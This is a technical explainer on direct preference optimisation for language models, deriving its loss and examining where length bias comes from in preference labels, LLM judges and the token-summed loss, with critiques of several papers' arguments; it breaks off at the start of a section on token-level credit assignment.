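# Token-level DPO and length bias in preference-trained language models

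## How direct preference optimisation trains a language model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to people's preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. DPO replaces both steps with training on a single classification loss. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO also tends to make answers longer.

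### Tokens, responses and preference pairs

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, a program samples a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it samples a special token that marks the end of the response. The length of an answer therefore depends on when the end token is sampled, and training can change that token's probability as it can any other token's.

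Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. In the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over responses (often called a policy), and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$. The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer, and for a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each, it is about $10^{-30}$. This is one reason to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

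Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, explains that the pretrained model continues a text and does not reliably answer a question. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate good responses to prompts. DPO usually starts from a model that has been through SFT.

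DPO trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model responses and a human label marking the preferred one. In newer datasets, a model often does the labelling instead. For Apertus 1.5, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, the developers drew responses from a pool of 24 models of very different sizes. A large judge model scored them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Whether a human or a model supplies it, the label applies to the whole response and does not record which sentences or tokens led to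 the preference.

### From preferences to a loss

To learn from such labels, DPO needs a rule that connects them to numbers. It takes the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, which supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two rewards alone:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

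The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The whole derivation relies on the fact that only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged.

The other ingredient is the objective of RLHF, which trades reward against drift from the starting model:

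$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is frozen and is normally a copy of the model at the start of training. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the prompts in the dataset and over the responses that $\pi_\theta$ generates. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_\theta$ is from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ weights this divergence as a penalty against the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Without the penalty, training could move the model towards text on which the reward is no longer accurate,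 or reduce its output to a few high-scoring answers.

For any given reward, this problem has an exact solution. Define a distribution that reweights the reference model by the exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Substitute this into the objective and, for each prompt, it becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \| \pi^*]$. The first term does not depend on $\pi_\theta$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, exactly when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum. As a recipe it is of little use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Take logarithms, rearrange, and the reward appears in terms of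 the optimal model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable term depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference label, written entirely in terms of two language models. Put $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $h_\theta$ for the log-ratio of a response:

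$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Fitting $\pi_\theta$ to the labels by maximum likelihood then means minimising the DPO loss, an average over all the preference pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ is called the implicit reward because no separate reward model computes it. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

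The equivalence with RLHF assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it concerns the optimum, which a finite dataset may not determine. The source of the pairs also matters. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both responses. When Rafailov and colleagues had no matching SFT model for a public dataset, they first fine-tuned one on the chosen responses to bring the reference closer to the data. Apertus 1.5's pool of 24 models is far from the original recipe, and such departures from theory are not unusual in practice.

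### A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens

Since both models compute the probability of a response as a product over tokens, the log-ratio splits into one term per token, with no approximation:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose that the chosen response to a complaint about a dead internet connection is "Restart the router", that each word is one token, and (to keep it short) that the end token does not count. Partway through training the probabilities might be these:

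| Token | Trained model | Reference model | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| router | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| Whole response | 0.096 | 0.040 | 2.4 | 0.875 |

The last row is the same whether one multiplies down the columns and takes the logarithm of 2.4 or adds the three log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward is 0.088. If the rejected response has a log-ratio of −0.5, its implicit reward is −0.05 and the margin is 0.138. The predicted probability of the label is then $\sigma(0.138) = 0.534$, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.534 = 0.627$. At the start of training, when the trained model equals the reference, every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$.

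In the example, "the" has become less likely than it was, even though it is in the preferred response. This has no separate effect on the loss, which depends only on the sum over tokens. Each token has a coefficient of exactly one in that sum, so the total token weight of a response (the sum of its coefficients) equals its length, which is 3 here and 300 for an answer a hundred times as long. Because of this sum, DPO can also be read as training on a series of token-level decisions, each with its own implicit reward.

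### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase it, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward. The reference model is frozen, so it has no gradient of its own and survives only inside the sigmoid.

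Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The sigmoid weight sets the strength of that push. It is 0.466 in the router example, 0.95 for a pair that the implicit reward orders wrongly by 3, and 0.05 for a pair that it orders correctly by 3, so training gives more weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

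Each preference pair has a single sigmoid weight, which scales the gradient of every token in both responses equally. The gradient of a response's log-probability is an unweighted sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. A decisive fact and a polite opening phrase can still move the parameters by different amounts because their gradients differ, but the loss gives neither extra weight.

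The margin measures change relative to the reference model, so it can also grow while the model still assigns the chosen response a lower probability than the rejected one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that, after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

### Where developers still use DPO

Reinforcement learning has since returned in a form that needs no learned reward, because a program checks the outcome, such as whether the tests pass or the answer matches. DPO is still used alongside it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of fully open models trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the version that answers without a visible chain of reasoning, they adjusted the lengths in the preference data to encourage concise responses.

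*Apertus 1.5*, from October 2026, reverses this order and applies DPO after reinforcement learning. Its developers used offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset as in the derivation above, and online DPO. The online version samples new responses from the current model at every step, has a judge pick the best and the worst, and applies the loss to that pair. The developers used only online DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. Online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle, so they added an offline stage before it. Preference training raised the average over their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger.

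The two stages also show that a value of $\beta$ means little unless the form of the loss is also given. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The Apertus developers used 0.1 online and 25 offline, but their offline loss divides each log-ratio by the response length. For a 250-token response, 25 divided by 250 is 0.1 per token, the same as Rafailov and colleagues' default.

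Other 2026 releases follow the plainer pattern. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DPO directly after SFT, and *Jais 2* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models, reports DPO training on more than 200,000 pairs. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), DPO is the last of three post-training stages. The developers behind *Rufus-Air* (2026) preferred reinforcement learning against a reward model to DPO, because the reward then acts on the model's own outputs instead of a fixed dataset. They also added a penalty on over-long responses. These examples all come from projects that publish their recipes, so they are weak evidence of what closed laboratories do.

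### How researchers measure the result

The simplest measure of length is the average over a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, but the units vary. Park and colleagues count tokens, as do LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The documentation of AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic benchmark, uses characters and defines one answer as significantly longer than another when the gap exceeds 30 characters. An English token averages very roughly four characters, so comparing a token count with a character count can be off by a factor of four.

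Researchers usually measure quality by having a strong model judge two answers to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from a baseline. The win rate is the judge's average preference for the tested model's answer. The wording of the judge's prompt can change the win rate considerably. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from an RLHF model. GPT-4 favoured the DPO summaries 47% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the important points, and 54% when it also mentioned conciseness. Human raters favoured them 58% of the time. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

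Three benchmarks recur in work on DPO. Meng and colleagues set out their standard configurations:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, and reports a raw and a length-controlled win rate.
- Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving queries, with an older GPT-4 as baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and reports a win rate.
- MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and a GPT-4 judge grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10.

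The length-controlled win rate comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It is an estimate of what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. To get it, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

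$$q = \sigma\left( s_m - s_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}\big(\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)\big)}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \right)$$

The terms $s_m$ and $s_b$ stand for the general strength of the two models. The middle term holds the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation and passed through $\tanh$, so that extra length has diminishing returns, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the size of the effect. In the last term $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction and the $\psi$ coefficients express how each model responds to it. Once the fit is done, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

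$$\mathrm{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(s_m - s_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, the length coefficient is 1, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its raw win rate would be 68%, and its length-controlled win rate would be 50%.

The correction makes win rates much less sensitive to answer length. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected score can still be gamed. Cutting GPT-4's weaker answers down to a few characters raised its score from 3.7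 to 25.9 under a naive version of the correction, and to 12.2 with a safeguard added. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and in English.

A model can have a high length-controlled win rate and still write long answers, because the regression removes only the estimated effect of length on the judge. When Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it with their own variant of DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its average answer on the AlpacaEval leaderboard grew from 1,571 to 1,833 units.

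## Where length bias comes from

DPO can make a model write longer answers for several reasons. The preference labels may favour long answers, and so may the judges, which often supply those labels and later score the trained model. The loss also depends on length because it sums one log-ratio per token. Once training begins to lengthen the answers, the model can generate text longer than the responses in its preference data, and there are no labels at those lengths to mark an answer as too long. These sources need separate treatment because correcting either the loss or the judge leaves the other unchanged.

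### Labels that favour longer answers

In two standard human-labeled datasets, the chosen response is slightly longer than the rejected one on average. Park and colleagues counted the tokens in Anthropic HH, which contains dialogues that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in TL;DR, which pairs Reddit posts with short summaries.

| Dataset | Chosen, mean | Rejected, mean | Chosen, median | Rejected, median | Standard deviation |
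|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 | about 74 |
| TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 | about 14 |

The mean lengths differ by 3.9 tokens (5%) on HH and 2.7 tokens (8%) on TL;DR. Both differences are small compared with the spread of lengths within each dataset.

Such a gap in average length does not by itself show bias, because fuller answers may be better, in which case the labels reward quality and length comes along with it. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that verbosity differs from attributes such as race or gender in fairness research, because an evaluator ought to take it into account. Finding length bias in the labels would require comparing answers of equal quality, and average lengths do not control for quality.

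*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference training, repeats the common claim that the DPO gradient encourages verbosity if chosen responses are systematically longer. When training raises the probability of the token at some position, it lowers the probability of every alternative there, including the end token. Training on a chosen response of 200 tokens therefore teaches the model to continue at nearly 200 positions and to stop at one. Lowering the probability of a rejected response of 100 tokens makes the model less likely to stop at that response's last position. If the chosen response is the shorter one, the same updates teach the model to stop earlier.

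Most of this effect occurs at the few positions where an answer might reasonably finish. The gradient on the end token's score is proportional to the token's current probability, which is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher at those positions.

### Judges that favour longer answers

When a language model labels the preference data, its bias toward longer answers passes into the dataset. A similar model often scores the trained model afterwards, so the same bias can both lengthen the answers and raise their scores.

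In early work on GPT-4, Saito and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts and had the model compare pairs of them in both orders. It tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. But the longer answers might have been better, so they turned to HH, which has human labels. They took the judge's error rate on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer and subtracted its error rate on pairs where people had chosen the longer one. The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. People in this dataset also tended to prefer longer answers, so a judge with exactly the same tendency and some random errors would also score above zero.

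Newer judges differ a good deal from one another. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, took 50 answers and had a model pad each one to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call such a pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the padded answer minus the share in which it preferred the original:

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
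|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a difference of six pairs and −0.04 a difference of two, so neither is good evidence of a preference for shorter answers. The two highest scores are well outside that range. Soumik also tested 25 full answers against versions cut to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Llama and Gemini Pro could evidently recognise a complete answer, but they also rewarded filler. Four of the five judges preferred markdown formatting to plain prose more strongly than they preferred either longer or shorter answers. All five models are more than a year old.

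The most recent measurement, in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), used summaries of 200 Guardian science articles written by four open models. Four judge set-ups, one using a model that had also written summaries, compared them in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge picked a winner, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. Zarei and colleagues then had the models revise each summary until it was close to 10% of the article's length. The average gap fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Length probably accounts for much of the 17-point drop, but the revisions also changed the content, and a longer first draft may have covered more of the article. The study did not compare the judges' verdicts with human ones.

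A judge that prefers longer answers can make a training run look better than it is. In one run on HH, Park and colleagues found that DPO's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. With further training, the answers kept getting longer and the model kept drifting from the reference model, but the win rate did not improve. They attribute this to DPO quickly learning to write at length, which GPT-4 rewarded, and failing to pick up subtler features of the preferences.

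### How length enters the loss

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, write DPO and several of its variants in a common form that makes the role of length easy to see. Let $q_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$ and $\omega_t$ the weight that the loss puts on it. The margin $m$ is then

$$m = \beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\omega^w_t\, q^w_t \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\omega^l_t\, q^l_t\right)$$

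where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. DPO sets every weight to 1, so the total token weights of the two responses (the sums of their $\omega_t$) differ by

$$\delta = \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\omega^w_t - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\omega^l_t = |y_w| - |y_l|$$

Credit assignment and total token weight are separate choices, even though many methods change both at once. A method can shift weight between the tokens of a response and leave $\delta$ unchanged, or shrink $\delta$ without identifying which tokens mattered.

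Li and colleagues attribute DPO's length bias to $\delta$, which is positive for most pairs. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, argues that the margin grows with the number of tokens when log-ratios are summed, so part of it reflects length instead of quality. The model's developers therefore divided each sum by the response's length.

An example shows when the argument holds. In it, $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token in both has a log-ratio of +0.02. Training has changed both responses by the same amount per token, but the implicit reward is $0.1 \times 200 \times 0.02 = 0.4$ for the chosen response and 0.2 for the rejected one, so the margin $m$ is +0.2. The other rows swap the lengths, the sign of the log-ratios, or both. The last column is the sigmoid weight, $\sigma(-m)$.

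| Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens | Log-ratio per token | Margin | Sigmoid weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | +0.02 | +0.2 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 200 | +0.02 | −0.2 | 0.550 |
| 200 | 100 | −0.02 | −0.2 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 200 | −0.02 | +0.2 | 0.450 |

In the second row, the margin would rise to zero only if the short chosen response had a log-ratio of 0.04 per token, twice that of the rejected response. In the third row, the chosen response is again the longer one, but its length now lowers the margin.

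The general rule follows from splitting the sum. Write $\bar q_w$ and $\bar q_l$ for the mean log-ratio per token in each response, and $\bar q$ for the average of those two means. Then

$$m = \beta\left[\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2}\,(\bar q_w - \bar q_l) \;+\; \bar q\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right]$$

The first term compares how much training has changed the two responses' log-probabilities per token. The second is the contribution of the length difference, and its sign and size depend on $\bar q$. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so a difference in length has no effect on the margin. Later it can increase or decrease the margin.

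Which of these happens depends on whether one measures the trained model's own answers or the responses in the dataset. On the model's own answers, the log-ratios are positive on average and their sum tends to rise with length, as *LaSeR* (2025) illustrates with 32 attempts by a reasoning model at one competition problem. But DPO computes its margin on the responses in the dataset. Several groups have observed that the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fall during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) expect this when developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses. The average log-ratio of those responses is then roughly the negative of a KL divergence, so it falls below zero as soon as training changes the model. Under those conditions the third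 row of the table is the realistic one, and a longer chosen response gets a smaller margin.

### Whether longer chosen responses get larger updates

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO overestimates the reward of a chosen response when it is much longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when it is shorter. In their account, overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, so the model learns mostly from long chosen responses and neglects good short ones. Their variant of DPO, SamPO, randomly drops tokens from the longer response so that the same number count from each.

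The example supports the first step only when the log-ratios are positive, and the second step fails even then. An inflated margin lowers the sigmoid weight, as if the model had already learned the pair. With log-ratios of +0.02, the weight is 0.450 when the chosen response is longer and 0.550 when it is shorter, so the pair with the short chosen response gets about 22% more weight on every token. The paper's gradient formula contains the same factor, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin, so it contradicts the verbal claim.

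Each token adds a gradient to the sum, so length could still enlarge the update. But a pair with a 200-token response and a 100-token response contributes 300 token gradients whichever response is preferred. The preference changes how many tokens DPO pushes in each direction. If the longer response is preferred, DPO pushes 200 tokens up and 100 down; if the shorter one is preferred, it pushes 100 up and 200 down. This imbalance exists from the first step of training, when all the margins are zero, and is a better reason than inflated rewards to worry about total token weight.

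### The argument from likelihood

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different theoretical argument. Their method, LD-DPO, reduces the weight of the tokens by which the longer response exceeds the shorter. To explain why DPO needs it, they differentiate the loss with respect to the likelihoods of the two responses. In the notation used here, the derivatives are

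$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to each response's likelihood is inversely proportional to that likelihood. Likelihood falls with length, so the longer response usually has the larger derivative. Liu and colleagues conclude that when the chosen response is longer, DPO concentrates on making it more likely. When the rejected response is longer, DPO concentrates on suppressing it, which does not necessarily make the shorter chosen response more likely. The combined effect would be to make the model more verbose.

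The derivatives are correct, but training does not adjust likelihoods directly. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$, and the chain rule brings in another factor. For the chosen response,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\;\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

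The likelihood cancels in the gradient for both the chosen and the rejected response, leaving coefficients of the same size, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the likelihoods of a 100-token and a 200-token response differ by a factor of about $10^{30}$, and so do the derivatives of the loss with respect to those likelihoods, which the argument compares. If that ratio governed training, the shorter response would have no detectable effect on the model.

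*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* contains a similar error. It says that when the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, the DPO loss has a larger derivative with respect to the rejected response's log-likelihood than with respect to the chosen response's. The two derivatives are always equal in size.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the difference between the two log-likelihoods for pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 60,000 pairs, and found that it closely follows the difference in length. This would be expected of any language model, since every additional token lowers the likelihood. DPO's margin subtracts the corresponding difference under the reference model, which is identical at the start of training. The plot therefore leaves out the part of the loss that removes this dependence. LD-DPO could still shorten answers for other reasons, since it changes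 the total token weight.

### An experiment with longer and shorter chosen responses

Lu and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is more informative than their argument about rewards. They extracted two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, selected only by length. In one, the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each subset and on the full dataset, with DPO's loss and with SamPO's. They scored the resulting models by their average over five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, instruction following, physical common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. Tulu 2 averaged 49.69 before preference training.

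| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen responses lowered benchmark scores sharply. The largest drop was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. The IFEval score was 37.17 before training, 37.89 after DPO on the pairs with longer chosen responses, and 6.00 after DPO on the pairs with shorter ones. IFEval accounts for about 6 of the 10 points between the two DPO averages, but scores on the other four benchmarks also fell.

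The two subsets contain different prompts and answers, so a difference between their scores could reflect something other than length. The comparison across the middle row avoids this problem because it uses the same pairs and changes only the loss. SamPO scores 9 points higher there, so summing over all tokens evidently contributes to the collapse.

The paper's explanation is that DPO underestimates the reward on these pairs and so learns too little from them. But a model that learned too little would stay near its starting score of 49.69, and this one fell 9 points below it, which suggests that the updates were large and harmful. An imbalance in token counts fits the drop better. When the rejected response is always the longer one, DPO lowers the probability of more tokens than it raises in every pair, and SamPO equalizes the two counts. SamPO may also have helped merely by using fewer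 tokens, which makes each update weaker. A DPO run with a lower learning rate would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

On the short-chosen pairs, SamPO scored 49.73, almost exactly the score before training, so it prevented the damage but gained nothing on these benchmarks. The paper gives no answer lengths for this experiment. The experiment shows that DPO can badly hurt benchmark scores when the chosen responses are shorter, but it does not test whether pairs with longer chosen responses make a model verbose.

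### Answers longer than the training data

The most direct evidence that DPO lengthens answers comes from sampling the trained model. Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH and on TL;DR with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. DPO's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the preference data, well outside the datasets' usual range. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

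Later experiments on UltraFeedback found smaller increases. Liu and colleagues applied DPO to six models, and the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew by between 8% and 41%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average rose from 326 to 393 tokens. Lu and colleagues used the same model, dataset and benchmark and found almost no growth (421 tokens before and 422 after), though the average for their Tulu 2 model rose from 262 to 372. Details of the training and sampling set-up must matter a good deal.

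It may seem that a gap of 3 or 4 tokens in the labels cannot explain a doubling. A rough calculation suggests that it can explain much of it. Suppose the reference model generated both responses in every pair and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the rewards of the two responses are close, the chosen one will be longer on average by about the covariance of reward and length, $\mathrm{Cov}(r, |y|)$. DPO's ideal solution reweights the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, and to a first approximation this raises the average length by the same covariance divided by $\beta$. Hence

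$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[|y|\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[|y|\big] \;\approx\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|y_w|\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[|y_l|\big]}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that the length gap in the labels becomes ten times as large in the model's answers, reaching 39 tokens on HH and 27 on TL;DR. If the model started from the average length of the chosen responses, its answers would grow to about 1.5 times that length on HH and 1.7 times on TL;DR. The approximation is crude, particularly for HH, where a few very long responses would tend to push the true figure higher, and real training may not reach the ideal solution. But the formula gives the right order of magnitude and agrees with the finding that a smaller $\beta$ makes answers longer. A weak association between length and preference is enough to produce this growth without any flaw in the loss, whether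 or not the longer answers were better.

Park and colleagues attribute the growth to how the implicit reward behaves outside the training data. They found little or no correlation between implicit reward and length for responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward for the trained model's own responses. They infer that the model learned a weak link between length and reward and extrapolates it to lengths that the preference data doesn't cover.

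The contrast is striking, but part of it comes from summing the log-ratios. They are positive on average for a model's own answers, so their sum would tend to rise with length even if training had rewarded something other than length. Either extrapolation or simple addition would therefore produce a high correlation on these answers.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression in 2024 with Pythia models on TL;DR. Length explained more of the variance in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and more in models that had stayed closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on simple features such as length. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the models with the most freedom wrote the longest answers, because the share of variance that length explains can fall while average length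 rises.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that a reward's measured dependence on length depends on both the reward and the set of responses, so it can be zero on one set and large on another. An implicit reward can therefore pass a test for length bias on the original preference pairs and still be associated with long answers after training. They recommend also measuring changes in the length of the model's own answers and in other traits, such as expressed confidence, because correcting for length can shift the training pressure to those traits. In their experiment, which used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, a length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

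## What it means to give credit to single tokens

Credit assignment means deciding how much each token contributed to a preference. To do this, researchers use reinforcement learning's description of writing, in which a single token can receive a reward.

### Writing as a series of decisions

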